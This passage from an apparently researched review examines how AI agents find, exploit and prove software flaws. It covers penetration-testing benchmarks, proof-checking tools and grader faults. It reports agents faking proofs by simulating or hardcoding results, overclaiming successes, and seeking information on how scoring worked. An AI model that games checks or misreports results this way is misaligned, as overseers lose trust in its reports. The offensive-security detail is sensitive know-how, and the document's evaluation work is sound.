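GPT-4.1 succeeded about three times as often in EnIGMA as in PentestGPT, so many of its failures in PentestGPT can't have been due to missing ability. Yu and colleagues suggest that EnIGMA's tools are easier for a model to use. But EnIGMA's advantage disappeared with GPT-5.1, which did best in PentestAgent. The best set-up for one model may be the worst for its successor, so benchmarking both with the same software can give a misleading measure of how much the new model has improved.

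It is much harder to establish that an agent lacks an ability than that a set-up failed to elicit it, because a single success proves the ability exists, while an agent that has failed in every set-up so far might still succeed in another. On some competition challenges, agents improved after reading their own failure logs, which also suggests that their earlier failures were not due to missing ability.

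Better models also help, although the table of causes can hide this. After PentestGPT and PentestAgent were upgraded to GPT-5.1, their combined successes rose from 10 to 34, and the number of runs with "procedure not built" fell from 83 to 66. Yu and colleagues emphasise that this problem stayed about as common, which is true as a share of failed runs, but there were fewer failed runs after the upgrade.

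### Flaws that break an application's own rules

The largest audit, *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), covers flaws that are much harder to recognise. It presents AnonVul, a benchmark of 132 business-logic flaws in real open-source software. A business-logic flaw lets someone break one of an application's own rules by using one of its normal functions. The missing permission check in Lunary is a simple example.

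One of the flaws was in Graylog, a program for managing logs. Ordinary users could create access tokens for their own accounts, and the flaw let them create one for an administrator as well. The application responded the same way in both cases, with no crash or strange output, so an agent could notice the flaw only if it understood who should be able to create which token.

Yang and colleagues put a hidden check inside each application to detect one forbidden effect. They confirmed that a known exploit triggered the check on the flawed version but not on the repaired one. They also removed the software's name and other identifying details so that a model couldn't just recall the published flaw.

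Six agents tried each task twice, once with only the running application and once with its source code as well. Each attempt had a limit of 20 minutes and $5. The agents were told that they were looking for a logic flaw but not which one.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest success rate, at 23.11%, and the average for all six agents was 14.58%. Giving the agents source code raised the average from 11.11% to 18.06%. Of the 132 tasks, 69 were not solved by any agent, with or without source code.

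Yang and colleagues read all 1,353 failed attempts and assigned each a single main cause. The table shows the results for all six agents combined and for four of them separately.

| Main cause of failure | All six | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 | GLM 5.2 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't work out the rule being broken | 34.6% | 59.1% | 20.8% | 31.2% | 28.1% |
| Lost control of the test | 24.2% | 9.4% | 6.0% | 36.2% | 55.8% |
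| Went in the wrong direction | 22.2% | 10.3% | 50.9% | 11.5% | 7.6% |
| Misjudged its own results | 14.4% | 18.2% | 17.1% | 11.5% | 3.2% |
| Didn't use evidence it had | 4.5% | 3.0% | 5.1% | 9.6% | 5.2% |

One example from the largest class is a flaw in Gitea, a platform for hosting code. With a single ordinary request, a user with permission only to read a project could also retrieve a release that its owners hadn't published yet. In one attempt, GPT-5.4 reported four genuine defects in Gitea but missed this one. It did not identify the release as unpublished or the user's access to it as improper, so its skill at writing exploits made no difference.

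An agent can have a reasonable idea but fail to carry out the experiment that would test it. In Spree, an online shop, GLM 5.2 found the relevant code and then made 106 tool calls trying invented order numbers. It never placed an order, so it had no real one to test. In another application, the same model deleted a login key as its owner and then tried to delete it as a different user. The key was already gone, so the second attempt couldn't show whether a different user could delete it.

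Kimi K2.6 came closest to naming a flaw without proving it. In the source code of n8n, a tool for automating tasks, it found that the function for stopping a running job didn't check whether the job belonged to the user. It never tested whether one user could stop another's job, though a single test could have confirmed the flaw.

Such cases belong to the smallest class, which has 61 of the 1,353 failures. Some runs in other classes also came close, as GLM 5.2 did in Spree. Still, the agent in a failed AnonVul run did not typically know the flaw and fail only to exploit it.

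The causes also vary with the model. Opus 4.8 lost control of the test in 19 attempts and Kimi K2.6 in 139. Opus 4.8 usually managed to carry out its tests, so most of its remaining failures came from not understanding what to test. If other models improve in the same way, a larger share of their failures may also come from not understanding what to test.

In 72.1% of the failed attempts in AnonVul, the agent submitted no exploit, whereas most failed attempts in the Android benchmark delivered an exploit that had no recorded effect. But submission was optional in AnonVul because the hidden check monitored the application throughout, so an agent could test several ideas without submitting any of them.

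### What the software's name gives away

To measure how much knowing the software helps, Yang and colleagues restored the names on 20 of the tasks without mentioning the flaw. The success rate rose from 21.25% to 40.83%.

In one case, the file server Copyparty, successes rose from 2 of 12 attempts to all 12. Across the 20 tasks, agents explicitly referred to prior knowledge of the software in 31.3% of attempts, and in most of those they recalled something about its flaws.

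The name could also mislead. When Kimi K2.6 had the name Gitea, it spent the run on old Gitea flaws unrelated to the target. In all, 64 attempts changed from failure to success and 17 from success to failure. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since each combination was run only once. In a separate set of 20 reruns under unchanged conditions, five of ten successes became failures. Yang and colleagues deliberately included those five reversals, so the reruns show that such changes happen but not how common they are.

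It isn't obvious which of the two success rates is the better measure. The paper's title presents a choice between discovery and memorisation, and a benchmark that rewards a model for remembering a published flaw does overstate its ability to find new ones. But a model may also remember how a program usually handles accounts, which helps it find new flaws too, and a real attacker normally knows which program is running. The lower rate is probably a better guide to private software that the model has never seen. For well-known open-source software, the rate for new flaws may lie between the two.

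The causes of failure also changed when the names were restored. Only 7 of the 142 remaining failures (4.9%) came from not working out the rule, while 47.9% came from loss of control. This suggests that a model that knows the software often knows its rules. However, Yang and colleagues assigned a run to loss of control if its record was incomplete and it ended without a relevant exploit. They describe these labels as low-confidence, so the real change may be smaller.

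### More time and money

To test whether the 20-minute limit was a reason for the low scores, Yang and colleagues chose ten tasks that none of the six agents had solved and raised the limits to 60 minutes and $50. They also added GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, for a total of 160 planned attempts.

Eight succeeded. Provider safeguards blocked another 21, including all 20 by Astra, so the agents actually solved 8 of 139.

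Even those eight successes had little to do with the larger budget. Only three exceeded the original time and cost limits. The other five stayed within them, so a new attempt or a stronger model was enough. GPT-5.6 Sol, which wasn't in the main test, produced four of the eight, so its ability explains the results at least as well as the extra time does.

In one failed run, on the n8n task, GPT-5.6 Sol used a large budget of 238 turns and $13.18 without submitting anything. It tried thousands of guessed identifiers and many standard kinds of attack, but it never had one user try to stop another's job. More time doesn't help much if the right idea isn't among those the agent tests. Longer attempts were more successful in the competition challenges, where agents had usually confirmed the flaw already.

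These ten tasks were among the hardest in the benchmark, so more time might still help on the others. The result also doesn't show how Astra would have done.

### Why the audits disagree about discovery

The share of failures in which the agent didn't find the right flaw ranges from almost none to more than half.

| | Koyalwar | Yu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 54 web challenges | 20 known flaws, mostly in web software | 132 business-logic flaws in real applications |
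| What the agent knew about the flaw | Nothing | Its CVE identifier | That it was a logic flaw |
| What counted as success | The flag, by any route | The required result, through the named flaw | One particular forbidden effect |
| Failed runs read | 54 | 291 | 1,353 |
| Failures to find the right flaw | 1 to 8 (2% to 15%) | Not measured | 769 (57%) |

The 57% combines the attempts that didn't work out the rule with those that went in the wrong direction.

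The choice of models can't explain the disagreement, because both Koyalwar and Yang et al. tested Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2. In AnonVul, 69% of Opus 4.8's failures and 43% of GLM 5.2's fell into those two classes.

The type of flaw is the most natural explanation. Koyalwar's agents did well by recognising familiar signs, and one model called a flaw a "classic" example of its kind. A logic flaw has no such signs, because the same request can be harmless in one application and a serious breach in another. The results within AnonVul fit this idea. Agents did 10.8 percentage points better on flaws that depend on which user may act on which object, a common pattern that a model can learn to look for. They never solved a flaw that required interpreting the meaning or context of the data, though there were only about six of those, judging by the published rates.

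But the scoring rules also contribute to the difference in discovery failures. AnonVul gives no credit for a real flaw other than the intended one, so GPT-5.4 got none for the four defects it found in Gitea. In Koyalwar's Argus test, an agent that found another way in got the flag and wasn't counted as a failure. AnonVul would have had fewer discovery failures if it had accepted any real flaw, and the Argus test would have had more under a stricter rule.

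Hiding the software's name also made discovery harder. With the names restored, failing to work out the rule and going in the wrong direction together accounted for 39% of the failures on the 20 tasks, still well above the 15% maximum consistent with Koyalwar's figures. The hidden names therefore probably explain part of the difference, but something else must explain the rest, and the type of flaw is the best candidate. The audits don't show how much of the difference is due to the type of flaw. Measuring that would require testing familiar and application-specific flaws in the same programs, with the same criterion for success.

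For now, the finding that agents nearly always identify the right flaw applies only to flaws with a recognisable form. An organisation shouldn't expect an agent to find a missing rule in its billing system as reliably as an SQL injection.

### A review of 111 studies

A broader review provides evidence for some of these causes. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes the review, in which five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, examined 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026. They concluded that agents can handle separate stages of an attack but often lose track of passwords, sessions, user identities and network routes when they move from one stage to the next.

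This resembles the loss of control in AnonVul, where agents lost the accounts or data they needed for a test. The reviewers also found that agents accept plausible output as proof that an action worked, and have trouble recovering when an action fails. Both problems were common in the runs Yu and colleagues read. Both groups warn against letting the same model carry out an action and decide whether it succeeded.

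The agreement is useful but does little to settle the dispute over discovery. The review covers what an agent needs for a whole attack, which may involve moving through several computers, while the three audits mostly concern one application at a time. An agent can lose track of a stolen password only after it has found and used a flaw.

One result in the review suggests that some of these problems come from the software around the models. According to Markovic, a research system called Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 test networks, while the best of the systems compared with it did so in 3. Markovic doesn't say which models the systems used, so the difference may be partly due to the models.

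## Detection tools that test their own findings

Some detection tools try to trigger each flaw they name before reporting it as confirmed, because flaws are so rare that even an accurate detector can produce mostly false reports. Suppose one function in 10,000 has a flaw, and a detector correctly classifies 99% of both flawed and safe functions. In a million functions, it would flag 99 of the 100 flawed ones and 9,999 safe ones, so only about 1% of its reports would be true. Dolan-Gavitt made the same argument using a medical test for a rare disease in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference.

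Running the code removes many false reports, but few of the studies below measure how many true ones it also discards.

### From 376 findings to 144

OpenAnt, a free tool for finding flaws in source code, first uses ordinary software to discard code that outside input can't reach. Language models then pick out the code exposed to attackers and look for flaws in it. Next, a model tries to plan a realistic attack that exploits each flaw found, a stage called adversarial review. A model then writes a test for each surviving finding and runs it in a container, an isolated software environment.

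*OpenAnt* gives these totals for eight open-source projects. The models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which both date from 2025.

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| All functions | 64,132 |
| Reachable from outside input | 2,281 |
| Exposed to attackers | 586 |
| Flagged as possibly flawed | 376 |
| Kept after adversarial review | 190 |
| Confirmed by running a test | 144 |

The adversarial review consists entirely of written reasoning, so OpenAnt dropped 186 findings based on reasoning alone and only 46 for lack of a successful test.

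The reviewing model must assume a remote attacker who has a browser but no administrator password or access to the server. *Introducing OpenAnt*, by Knostic, the tool's maker, explains that without such limits a model will claim it can exploit almost anything. But some of the 186 may be real flaws that only an administrator or a local user can exploit. Nobody tested them, so it is unknown how many are real.

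Of the 46 findings that reached the final stage without confirmation, 24 were inconclusive, 13 were "not reproduced", 8 ended in an error and 1 was blocked. In the error cases, the test never ran properly, although the model could try to repair it.

Even "not reproduced" means only that a particular test didn't trigger the flaw. Each test had two minutes, one processor, 512 MB of memory and a read-only file system. A flaw that depends on several connected services or on exact timing could easily fail to appear under those conditions. If all 144 confirmations are correct, anywhere from 76% to 100% of the 190 could be real flaws.

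Some of the confirmations may be wrong, because the model writes the test that reports whether the flaw is confirmed. Knostic admits that some weakly designed tests confirm flaws, especially in C programs. *Ulysses* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably agents judge their own exploits. On small Python test programs, only 42% of the successes claimed by the paper's more elaborate agent system were correct, compared with 19% for a simple agent. The paper's tool, also called Ulysses, uses a separate program to decide whether an exploit worked. OpenAnt's error rate may well be lower, since its findings had already passed a review.

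The totals also depend heavily on two task-automation platforms, Flowise and n8n, which account for 113 of the 144 confirmations. In the encryption library OpenSSL, OpenAnt flagged 28 functions, kept 3 after review and confirmed 1.

### Python files that scanners had passed

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) looked for flaws in code that ordinary scanners do not flag. They ran two scanners on 1,355 Python samples and removed the 701 files that either one flagged. An agent using GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, then examined the other 654 and reported 394 candidate flaws, each pairing one file with one weakness class. A second agent using the same model tried to demonstrate each candidate by running code.

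The second agent made five independent attempts at each candidate, and the researchers counted it as confirmed only if at least three succeeded. This guards against an occasional run that wrongly reports success, but it can also reject real flaws that are difficult to exploit. For example, if the agent has a 40% chance of proving a real flaw in each run, it will succeed at least once in five runs 92% of the time, but three or more times only 32% of the time.

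Under this rule, the agent confirmed 120 candidates (30.5%) and partly confirmed another 20. It failed to trigger 208, and 46 were inconclusive. The confirmation rate varied with the source of the code.

| Source | Type of code | Candidates | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedCode | Tests of risky behaviour by coding agents | 315 | 106 (33.7%) |
| CyberNative | Vulnerable code written by language models | 42 | 12 (28.6%) |
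| SecurityEval | Programming tasks selected by people | 37 | 2 (5.4%) |

RedCode supplied 80% of the candidates, so the overall rate mostly reflects that collection. The two sources with high rates also contain deliberately risky or vulnerable code. Pourleyli and colleagues therefore warn against using the overall rate to predict how often ordinary code that passes a scanner is exploitable.

The weakness class mattered even more. The second agent confirmed all 29 candidates in two classes for weak random numbers, which an attacker may be able to predict. But proving such a flaw often only requires showing that the program uses an unsuitable random number generator, which the first agent could already see in the code. Both agents also used the same model, so the second was likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. For these classes, confirmation may add little evidence to the first agent's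 finding.

At the other extreme, the agent confirmed none of its candidates for code injection, unrestricted file upload or improper input validation. Some of these candidates may have been wrong from the start, especially those for input validation, because models in Sun and Meng's study often defaulted to that vague cause.

### Why the two tools differ on injection flaws

OpenAnt often confirmed injection flaws, but the Python study confirmed no code injection flaws, which let an attacker's input run as code. The table compares their confirmation rates for several classes of flaw. A dash means there is no published rate.

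| Weakness class | OpenAnt | Python study |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 100% | – |
| SQL and other database injection | 8 of 11 (73%) | – |
| Code injection | – | 0% |
| Path traversal | 16 of 18 (89%) | 7 of 35 (20%) |
| Resource exhaustion | 2 of 6 (33%) | 27 of 49 (55%) |
| Weak random numbers | – | 29 of 29 (100%) |

Path traversal lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. Resource exhaustion lets an attacker make a program use too much memory or time.

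The difference may arise because OpenAnt tests whole applications, whereas the Python study tested isolated files. A single file may lack the web server, database or other code needed to trigger the flaw, and the study's containers had no network access or external services. Results for the other classes partly support this explanation, since the Python agent did well on flaws involving random numbers and resource exhaustion, which it could often demonstrate within one file.

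According to Knostic, OpenAnt's model can choose to run the entire project or only part of it. Oke and colleagues describe how Ulysses ran its own command through a short, artificial Python function in a live web application. Whether the application is running may therefore matter more than its size.

The order of the filters could explain the difference just as well. Pourleyli and colleagues removed every file that a scanner had flagged before their agents began, and scanners are good at spotting obvious injection flaws. The remaining candidates were probably a mixture of subtle flaws and false alarms. OpenAnt dropped half of its findings through adversarial review before testing the rest. It confirmed 38% of the 376 findings it first flagged, not far above the Python study's 30.5%.

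The studies also used different models, and OpenAnt required one successful test while the Python study required three. The Python study has no published rate for SQL or command injection, so the injection classes don't match either. Isolation probably made some flaws harder to prove, but measuring how much of the difference it caused would require testing the same flaws both in isolated files and in running applications.

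### Starting from somebody else's report

AXE is a team of agents that tries to confirm a flaw that a person or another tool has reported. In *AXE*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the system with GPT-4o on the 40 web flaws in CVE-Bench, giving it each flaw's weakness class and location, the source code and a running copy of the application.

| Information supplied | Agents | Confirmed within five attempts |
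|---|---|---|
| Class, location, source code and running application | AXE team | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Class, location, source code and running application | Single agent | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| Running application only | AXE team without its code-reading agent | 4 of 40 (10%) |

The rise from 10% to 30% can't be attributed to the report alone, because the last test also withheld the source code. Oke and colleagues separated the two effects by providing source code in every condition. Details about the flaw still seemed to help. Ulysses proved 10 of 25 flaws when it also received the weakness class, affected component and intended effect, but only 4 without that information.

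The descriptions may need to be accurate, though. When Ulysses received a scanner's findings instead, it proved only 3 of the 25 flaws, since it also had to sort through false alarms. With one run per flaw, the difference between 3 and 4 means little, but the scanner clearly helped much less than an accurate description.

A correct weakness class can mislead an agent too. Sajadi and colleagues examined 25 of AXE's 28 failures and found that in 15 of them, AXE had misidentified what the flaw allowed. In four of those, the class or description had suggested too narrow an attack. For instance, AXE might treat a path traversal flaw as only allowing file reads when it allows creating or deleting files. Two other errors each contributed to 11 failures: choosing the wrong entry point and failing to meet preconditions such as logging in.

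All 40 flaws were real, so a maintainer who rejected every report AXE couldn't confirm would have discarded 28 true reports, or 70%. The loss should be much smaller with current models, which do far better on CVE-Bench. Sajadi and colleagues recommend that people review any report AXE fails to confirm.

A smaller test on Letta, a platform for building AI agents, had different results. The researchers gave AXE nine scanner findings about code that runs other code, and it produced exploits from four. Three of these led to the same known flaw, and the fourth led to one with no public record, though Letta's developers had already removed it. The researchers inspected the other five findings by hand and found no way for an outside attacker to exploit them.

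AXE was apparently right to leave the other findings in the Letta test unconfirmed, but each finding it left unconfirmed on CVE-Bench was a real flaw. Its failure to produce an exploit looks the same in both cases.

### What "zero false positives" leaves out

Dolan-Gavitt works for XBOW, a company that builds AI agents for security testing, so "zero false positives" is a vendor's claim. XBOW's agents must supply evidence, which ordinary software then checks, for example by confirming that the agent has captured a planted flag. By the time of the talk, XBOW had used this approach to report 174 flaws in publicly available software, with about 650 more waiting.

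The talk doesn't give the number of real flaws that these checks rejected. According to the slides, stricter checks miss more real flaws, and it is hard to automatically validate business-logic flaws and missing permission checks, a group that includes the Lunary flaw. The talk's title also needs a qualification, because a check can confirm behaviour that the developers intended, such as a storage device letting its users read any file.

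About 52% of the flaws XBOW reported were cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another person's browser. Software can check for these flaws without help from the target's owner, so the high share may partly reflect how easy they are to prove. Another tool, Antiproof, cannot confirm cross-site scripting because it has no check for it.

In *Antiproof*, Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026) used the tool of the same name to scan 50 widely used projects. It found 17,574 candidate flaws, triggered 1,212 of them in test environments and produced 510 working exploits. In a separate detection test, the tool found 64 of 66 known flaws, but the test didn't measure how many of those 64 it could exploit.

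The same limitation applies to the best recent results for commercial agents. Lbath and colleagues report that a security firm confirmed 96% of the findings from Aikido Attack, a publicly available agent. This is strong evidence that the agent's reports are true, but it doesn't measure how many real flaws the agent found and then discarded.

*Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on this question, although only for out-of-bounds memory access in compiled programs. The tool detected 18 of 20 known flaws. In seven program versions, the researchers ran the full check on all 623 candidates, and Veritas detected all nine known flaws there with no false reports.

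A detection tool can therefore require proof without losing many true findings. Memory flaws suit this approach because standard tools can detect an invalid memory access directly. However, the test was small, and Zheng and colleagues compiled the programs without the usual optimisations, which makes analysis easier.

They also checked a 10% sample of the candidates from the other programs. Veritas produced two false reports across all 957 candidates they checked. The 957 include candidates that Veritas itself rejected, so two in 957 isn't the share of its confirmed findings that were false, and it can't be compared directly with the 4% of Aikido Attack's findings that the security firm didn't confirm.

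### What confirmation costs

The published costs cover different amounts of work.

| Tool | Work covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAnt | One test on OpenSSL | $0.90 |
| Veritas | Checking one candidate | $1.79 and 4.6 minutes |
| Python study | Five attempts at one candidate | About 182,000 tokens |
| AXE | One Letta finding | About 1.4 million tokens and 8 minutes |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads or writes, and providers usually charge by the token.

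Running the tests accounted for a small part of OpenAnt's total cost of $1,461. Nearly three quarters went to working out which code was exposed to attackers. The average cost was about $10 per confirmed finding, but analyzing OpenSSL cost $443 and produced only one.

With Veritas, by contrast, proposing a candidate costs an average of $0.30, and checking it costs six times as much. At that rate, checking all 623 candidates in the fully tested programs would cost about $1,100, or roughly $124 for each of the nine known flaws. Zheng and colleagues suggest that removing duplicates and checking the most promising candidates first would reduce the cost.

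The type of software can change the price per exploit even more. Antiproof's complete scan of vLLM, a program for running language models, cost $62 and produced 49 working exploits, or about $1.26 each. Its scan of the FreeBSD operating system cost $460 and produced three, at about $153 each. Antiproof confirmed 180 flaws in FreeBSD by triggering them, but it could rarely turn them into exploits.

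Failed attempts can also use more tokens than successful ones, because an agent stops once it succeeds but otherwise keeps trying. On the Letta findings, AXE's successful attempts used an average of 723,000 input tokens, while its failed attempts used about 1.9 million each, as inferred from the published averages. AXE therefore used most of its input tokens on findings it couldn't confirm.

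## When the check itself is wrong

Benchmarks and detection tools that require proof use a check to decide whether an exploit worked. The check can accept an invalid proof (false credit) or reject a working exploit (false failure). Researchers have measured false credit much better than false failure. In one test, more than half of the accepted proofs were invalid.

### Proofs that never reach the flaw

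That test comes from Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not a Valid Exploit*. They built PoC-Gym, a framework in which agents write proofs of concept for known flaws in Java projects. They tried it on 20 flaws with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, all from 2025.

The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and a goal that another model wrote. It has up to ten tries, with feedback after each failure. In the basic set-up, a proof passes if it runs without an error and prints a success message. In the other set-up, the agent also gets a trace, which is a path that untrusted data could take through the program to a risky operation. The proof must also reach that operation to pass.

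Gezgin and colleagues then recorded which code each accepted proof executed and compared it with the flaw's known location. The counts below are out of 20 flaws.

| Agent and model | No trace: accepted | No trace: reached the flaw | With traces: accepted | With traces: reached the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 17 | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Codex, gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

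Without traces, the check accepted 52 proofs, 30 of which (58%) never ran the flawed code. The weakest model, gpt-oss-20b, ranked first on the automatic check and last on the location check.

Traces removed many false proofs but did not increase the number that reached the flaw, which fell from 22 to 21. That is a little disappointing, because agents with traces had up to five runs per flaw, each with a different trace, while agents without them had one.

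Across all runs, 51 of 116 accepted proofs (44%) missed the flawed code. The paper's first version also reports that manual inspection found 71.5% of proofs invalid, but the abstract applies this figure to successful and failed proofs together, while the discussion applies it only to successful ones. The discussion's definition fits the other numbers better. If 28.5% of all 338 runs had produced valid proofs, there would be about 96, yet only 65 passed both automatic checks. A later version says the manual review covered only proofs that had already failed the location check, so the 44% is the safer figure.

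The manual review found several kinds of invalid proof. The true share of invalid proofs is probably higher than 44%, because a proof can run the flawed code without exploiting it.

| Kind | What the proof does |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Imitates the flaw in its own code instead of using the project's |
| Hardcoding | Produces the harmful result directly |
| Bad validation | Reports success whether or not the attack worked |
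| Harmless use | Gets the expected result by using a function as its developers intended |
| Forced attempts | Tries many functions without a theory of where the flaw is |

In one simulation, the flaw was in a library that unpacks archives. The model wrote its own unpacking function with the same mistake and attacked that instead of the library, so the proof showed only that the model understood the kind of flaw.

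Some false proofs resulted from faulty goals rather than the agents' mistakes. A quarter of the model-written goals had nothing to do with the actual flaw, so agents given those goals were working towards the wrong result from the start.

*SmartPoC* (2025) warns of similar behaviour with smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. A proof can pass because the model has changed how the target contract behaves.

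### Separating the prover from the judge

Agents judge their own proofs poorly. In the penetration tests that Yu and colleagues studied, only 69 of the 132 successes that agents claimed were valid. *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the work among several agents. One compares a bug report with the code and rejects the report if its facts are wrong. Another writes and runs a proof, and a third runs the proof again and examines the evidence.

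On 12 large systems, including Firefox and Chromium, AnyPoC produced 37% more valid proofs for real bugs than ordinary coding agents and rejected 9.7 times as many false reports. It also led to the discovery of 121 new bugs, not all of them security flaws. Developers have confirmed 108 of them. The third agent is still a language model, so it could repeat a mistake in the second agent's reasoning, but it is less likely to accept output that the second agent invented.

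In Antiproof, ordinary software called an oracle makes the final decision. The oracle sets a challenge inside the test environment that only an attacker with the required ability should be able to solve, similar to ExploitBench's use of random values. Shakevsky and colleagues review each oracle with model agents and by hand. One oracle can check many flaws, which saves a lot of work, but a mistake in it would affect all of those checks.

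Some automatic checks are very accurate. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) measures whether coding agents introduce flaws into software by running prepared exploits against it. When the researchers repeated 100 successful attacks by hand, all 100 were real, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

This accuracy may be partly due to the prepared exploits, which the agents under test couldn't shape to suit the check. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written for the evaluator METR, found that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation sought information about how the scoring worked.

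### Errors in both directions in CVE-Bench

*CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) reports that the original benchmark gave agents false credit. Its developers became suspicious when a weak agent using GPT-4o kept succeeding at a fairly complex task. The grader confirmed that a forbidden effect had occurred but not that the attacked application had caused it. In a group of database tasks, the grader accepted signs of an attempted attack without evidence that the attack had taken effect. Two other tasks counted a failed login as a success.

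Correcting the cause-and-effect fault lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%, and correcting the database fault by up to 32.5%. These reductions can't be percentage points of the overall score, because the first fault affected only three of the 40 tasks (7.5%) and the second affected nine (22.5%). Subtracting the reductions from the original paper's 13% therefore wouldn't give a corrected result.

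*The CVE-Bench Grader Gap* (Bulanek, September 2026) reported faults with the opposite effect. Bulanek, the founder of Penetrify, which sells automated penetration tests, was testing an agent on the benchmark. In some runs, the grading program crashed before reaching a verdict, and the benchmark recorded the crash as a failed attack.

Bulanek traces the crashes to three kinds of fault. The grader can't handle some unusual states that an attack may leave behind, relies on a part of the target that an attacker can change, and sometimes waits indefinitely for a reply.

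He reproduced two of these faults without an agent. For one, he first ran the benchmark's own reference solution, and the grader correctly reported success. He then recreated the kind of leftover state that an attack can cause, and the grader crashed even though the attack had achieved its goal. This is good evidence that the benchmark can record a success as a failure.

It is weaker evidence that this happened to Bulanek's agent. The agent reported severe flaws in the affected runs, but it may not have achieved any of the eight effects the benchmark counts. Bulanek acknowledges that on some similar targets, the grader worked and correctly gave no credit to an agent that had found a flaw but achieved none of the effects.

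Bulanek is the only source for the crashes. He writes that he reported the faults to the developers and sent them fixes. The developers' account of version 2.0 supports him only in part. It describes more cautious time limits and timing faults that made results vary between runs, but no crashes that counted as failed attacks. Bulanek also doesn't state which version he tested. The benchmark had reached version 2.1.0 by January 2026, according to Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark*.

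Bulanek gives no corrected score, but he argues that the crashes lowered the best agents' scores most, because a successful attack is more likely to disrupt the target. This seems plausible, but the effect may be limited. OpenAI's agent later scored 90% on 34 of the tasks, so crashes could have caused it to fail at most a tenth of them. That limit may not apply to the six tasks OpenAI left out, or to agents that attack more disruptively.

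CVE-Bench may not be unusually error-prone. Kang, one of its developers, said in a talk that errors invalidate more than half the tasks in some agent benchmarks. Tests of repairs also produce false failures. *PatchEval* (2025) revised its tests in July 2026 because some had rejected working repairs that differed from the expected one.

### What three common checks miss

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say in *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* that a convincing proof must trigger the flaw in the vulnerable version, leave evidence that somebody else can observe, and fail on a version without the flaw. They find weaknesses in each of the three usual ways of checking this.

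Fixed checks look for a set list of effects and cover only a few types of flaw. An exploit whose effect isn't on the list counts as a failure. MobileCybench's probes missed five of 24 real flaws this way.

Generic output, such as an exit code or a line of text, can match the expected result by chance. PoC-Gym's basic check relied on this kind of output. Generic output can also hide a successful attack. A database may return a normal-looking response while leaking data, and someone who has bypassed a login can look like an ordinary user.

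Comparing versions is stricter, but it requires a repaired version. It can also mislead when the repair changes things unrelated to the flaw, because those changes, rather than the flaw, could make an input behave differently on the two versions.

A repair can be incomplete too. *P2Patch* (2026) collects proofs that still work after the official fix. The usual version comparison would reject these, although some may show that the fix is incomplete. For such cases, *P2Patch* instead requires a proof to work on both versions. It selects these cases by hand and reports them separately.

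Two flaws can also lead to the same result, so repairing one leaves the exploit working. Zhang and colleagues found no difference between the flawed and repaired versions for four successful MobileCybench runs out of 124, and this was the reason in one of the four.

Even a correct comparison may show little about which flaw the agent triggered. CyberBinGym compares how the two versions exit, and Wijayadi and colleagues warn that passing this check can encourage an agent to pursue a useless crash. On one task, Kimi K3 focused on a path where the program deliberately stops itself, while Codex found and exploited the intended memory flaw. A capable agent can also fail the check. In one case, Codex submitted a working exploit, but its separate crash input failed the comparison.

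Liu and colleagues combine several kinds of check in their own tool, Cve2PoC, ending with a version comparison where possible. That should reduce chance matches.

### Crediting any real flaw

A benchmark with one goal per target gives no credit for other real flaws. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, propose a protocol that avoids this. Most of them work for Ethiack, a penetration-testing company.

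The testers start with a list of the flaws they know about in a target. A model judge compares each of the agent's reports with the whole list and may match one report to several flaws. Ordinary software then makes as many pairs as possible from these matches, using each report and each flaw at most once, so an agent can't raise its score by reporting the same flaw repeatedly.

Suppose an online shop has one SQL injection flaw in its search page and another in its login form. An agent submits a vague report of SQL injection somewhere in the shop, which matches both flaws, and two reports that clearly describe the login flaw. The grading software pairs the vague report with the search flaw and one clear report with the login flaw, then treats the other clear report as a duplicate. The agent gets credit for two flaws, though it may never have noticed the one in the search page.

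Reports that match nothing on the list initially count as false. Experts review them periodically, add any real flaws to the list and recalculate the scores. A review like this could have credited GPT-5.4 with the four other defects it found in Gitea.

Because agents behave differently from run to run, Conde and colleagues recommend reporting the average result over several runs and how much the results vary. To compare two agents, they suggest a significance test and a measure of how large the difference is. Testers can rarely run an agent many times, so a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real.

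They also recommend combining the flaws found across all runs. If one agent finds the same five flaws in each of three runs and another finds four new ones each time, the first has the better average but the second finds 12 flaws in total. A company that tests its software regularly might prefer the second agent.

The protocol deals with false failures caused by narrow goals. But it grades written reports, so it would need a separate execution check to measure the gap between naming a vulnerability and proving it.

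### Which errors hide the gap and which inflate it

When a check accepts exploits that don't work, the gap between identifying a flaw and exploiting it looks smaller than it is. PoC-Gym gave its agents a description of each flaw, so any missing proof was a failure to turn that description into an exploit. In the 60 cases without traces, the automatic check found 8 such failures (13%), while the location check found at least 38 (63%).

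False failures inflate the gap by making an agent that wrote a working exploit appear unable to write one. Nobody has measured this effect as directly. Bulanek shows that it can happen but not how often, and the five flaws that MobileCybench's probes missed come from a small test of the probes, not from agents' runs.

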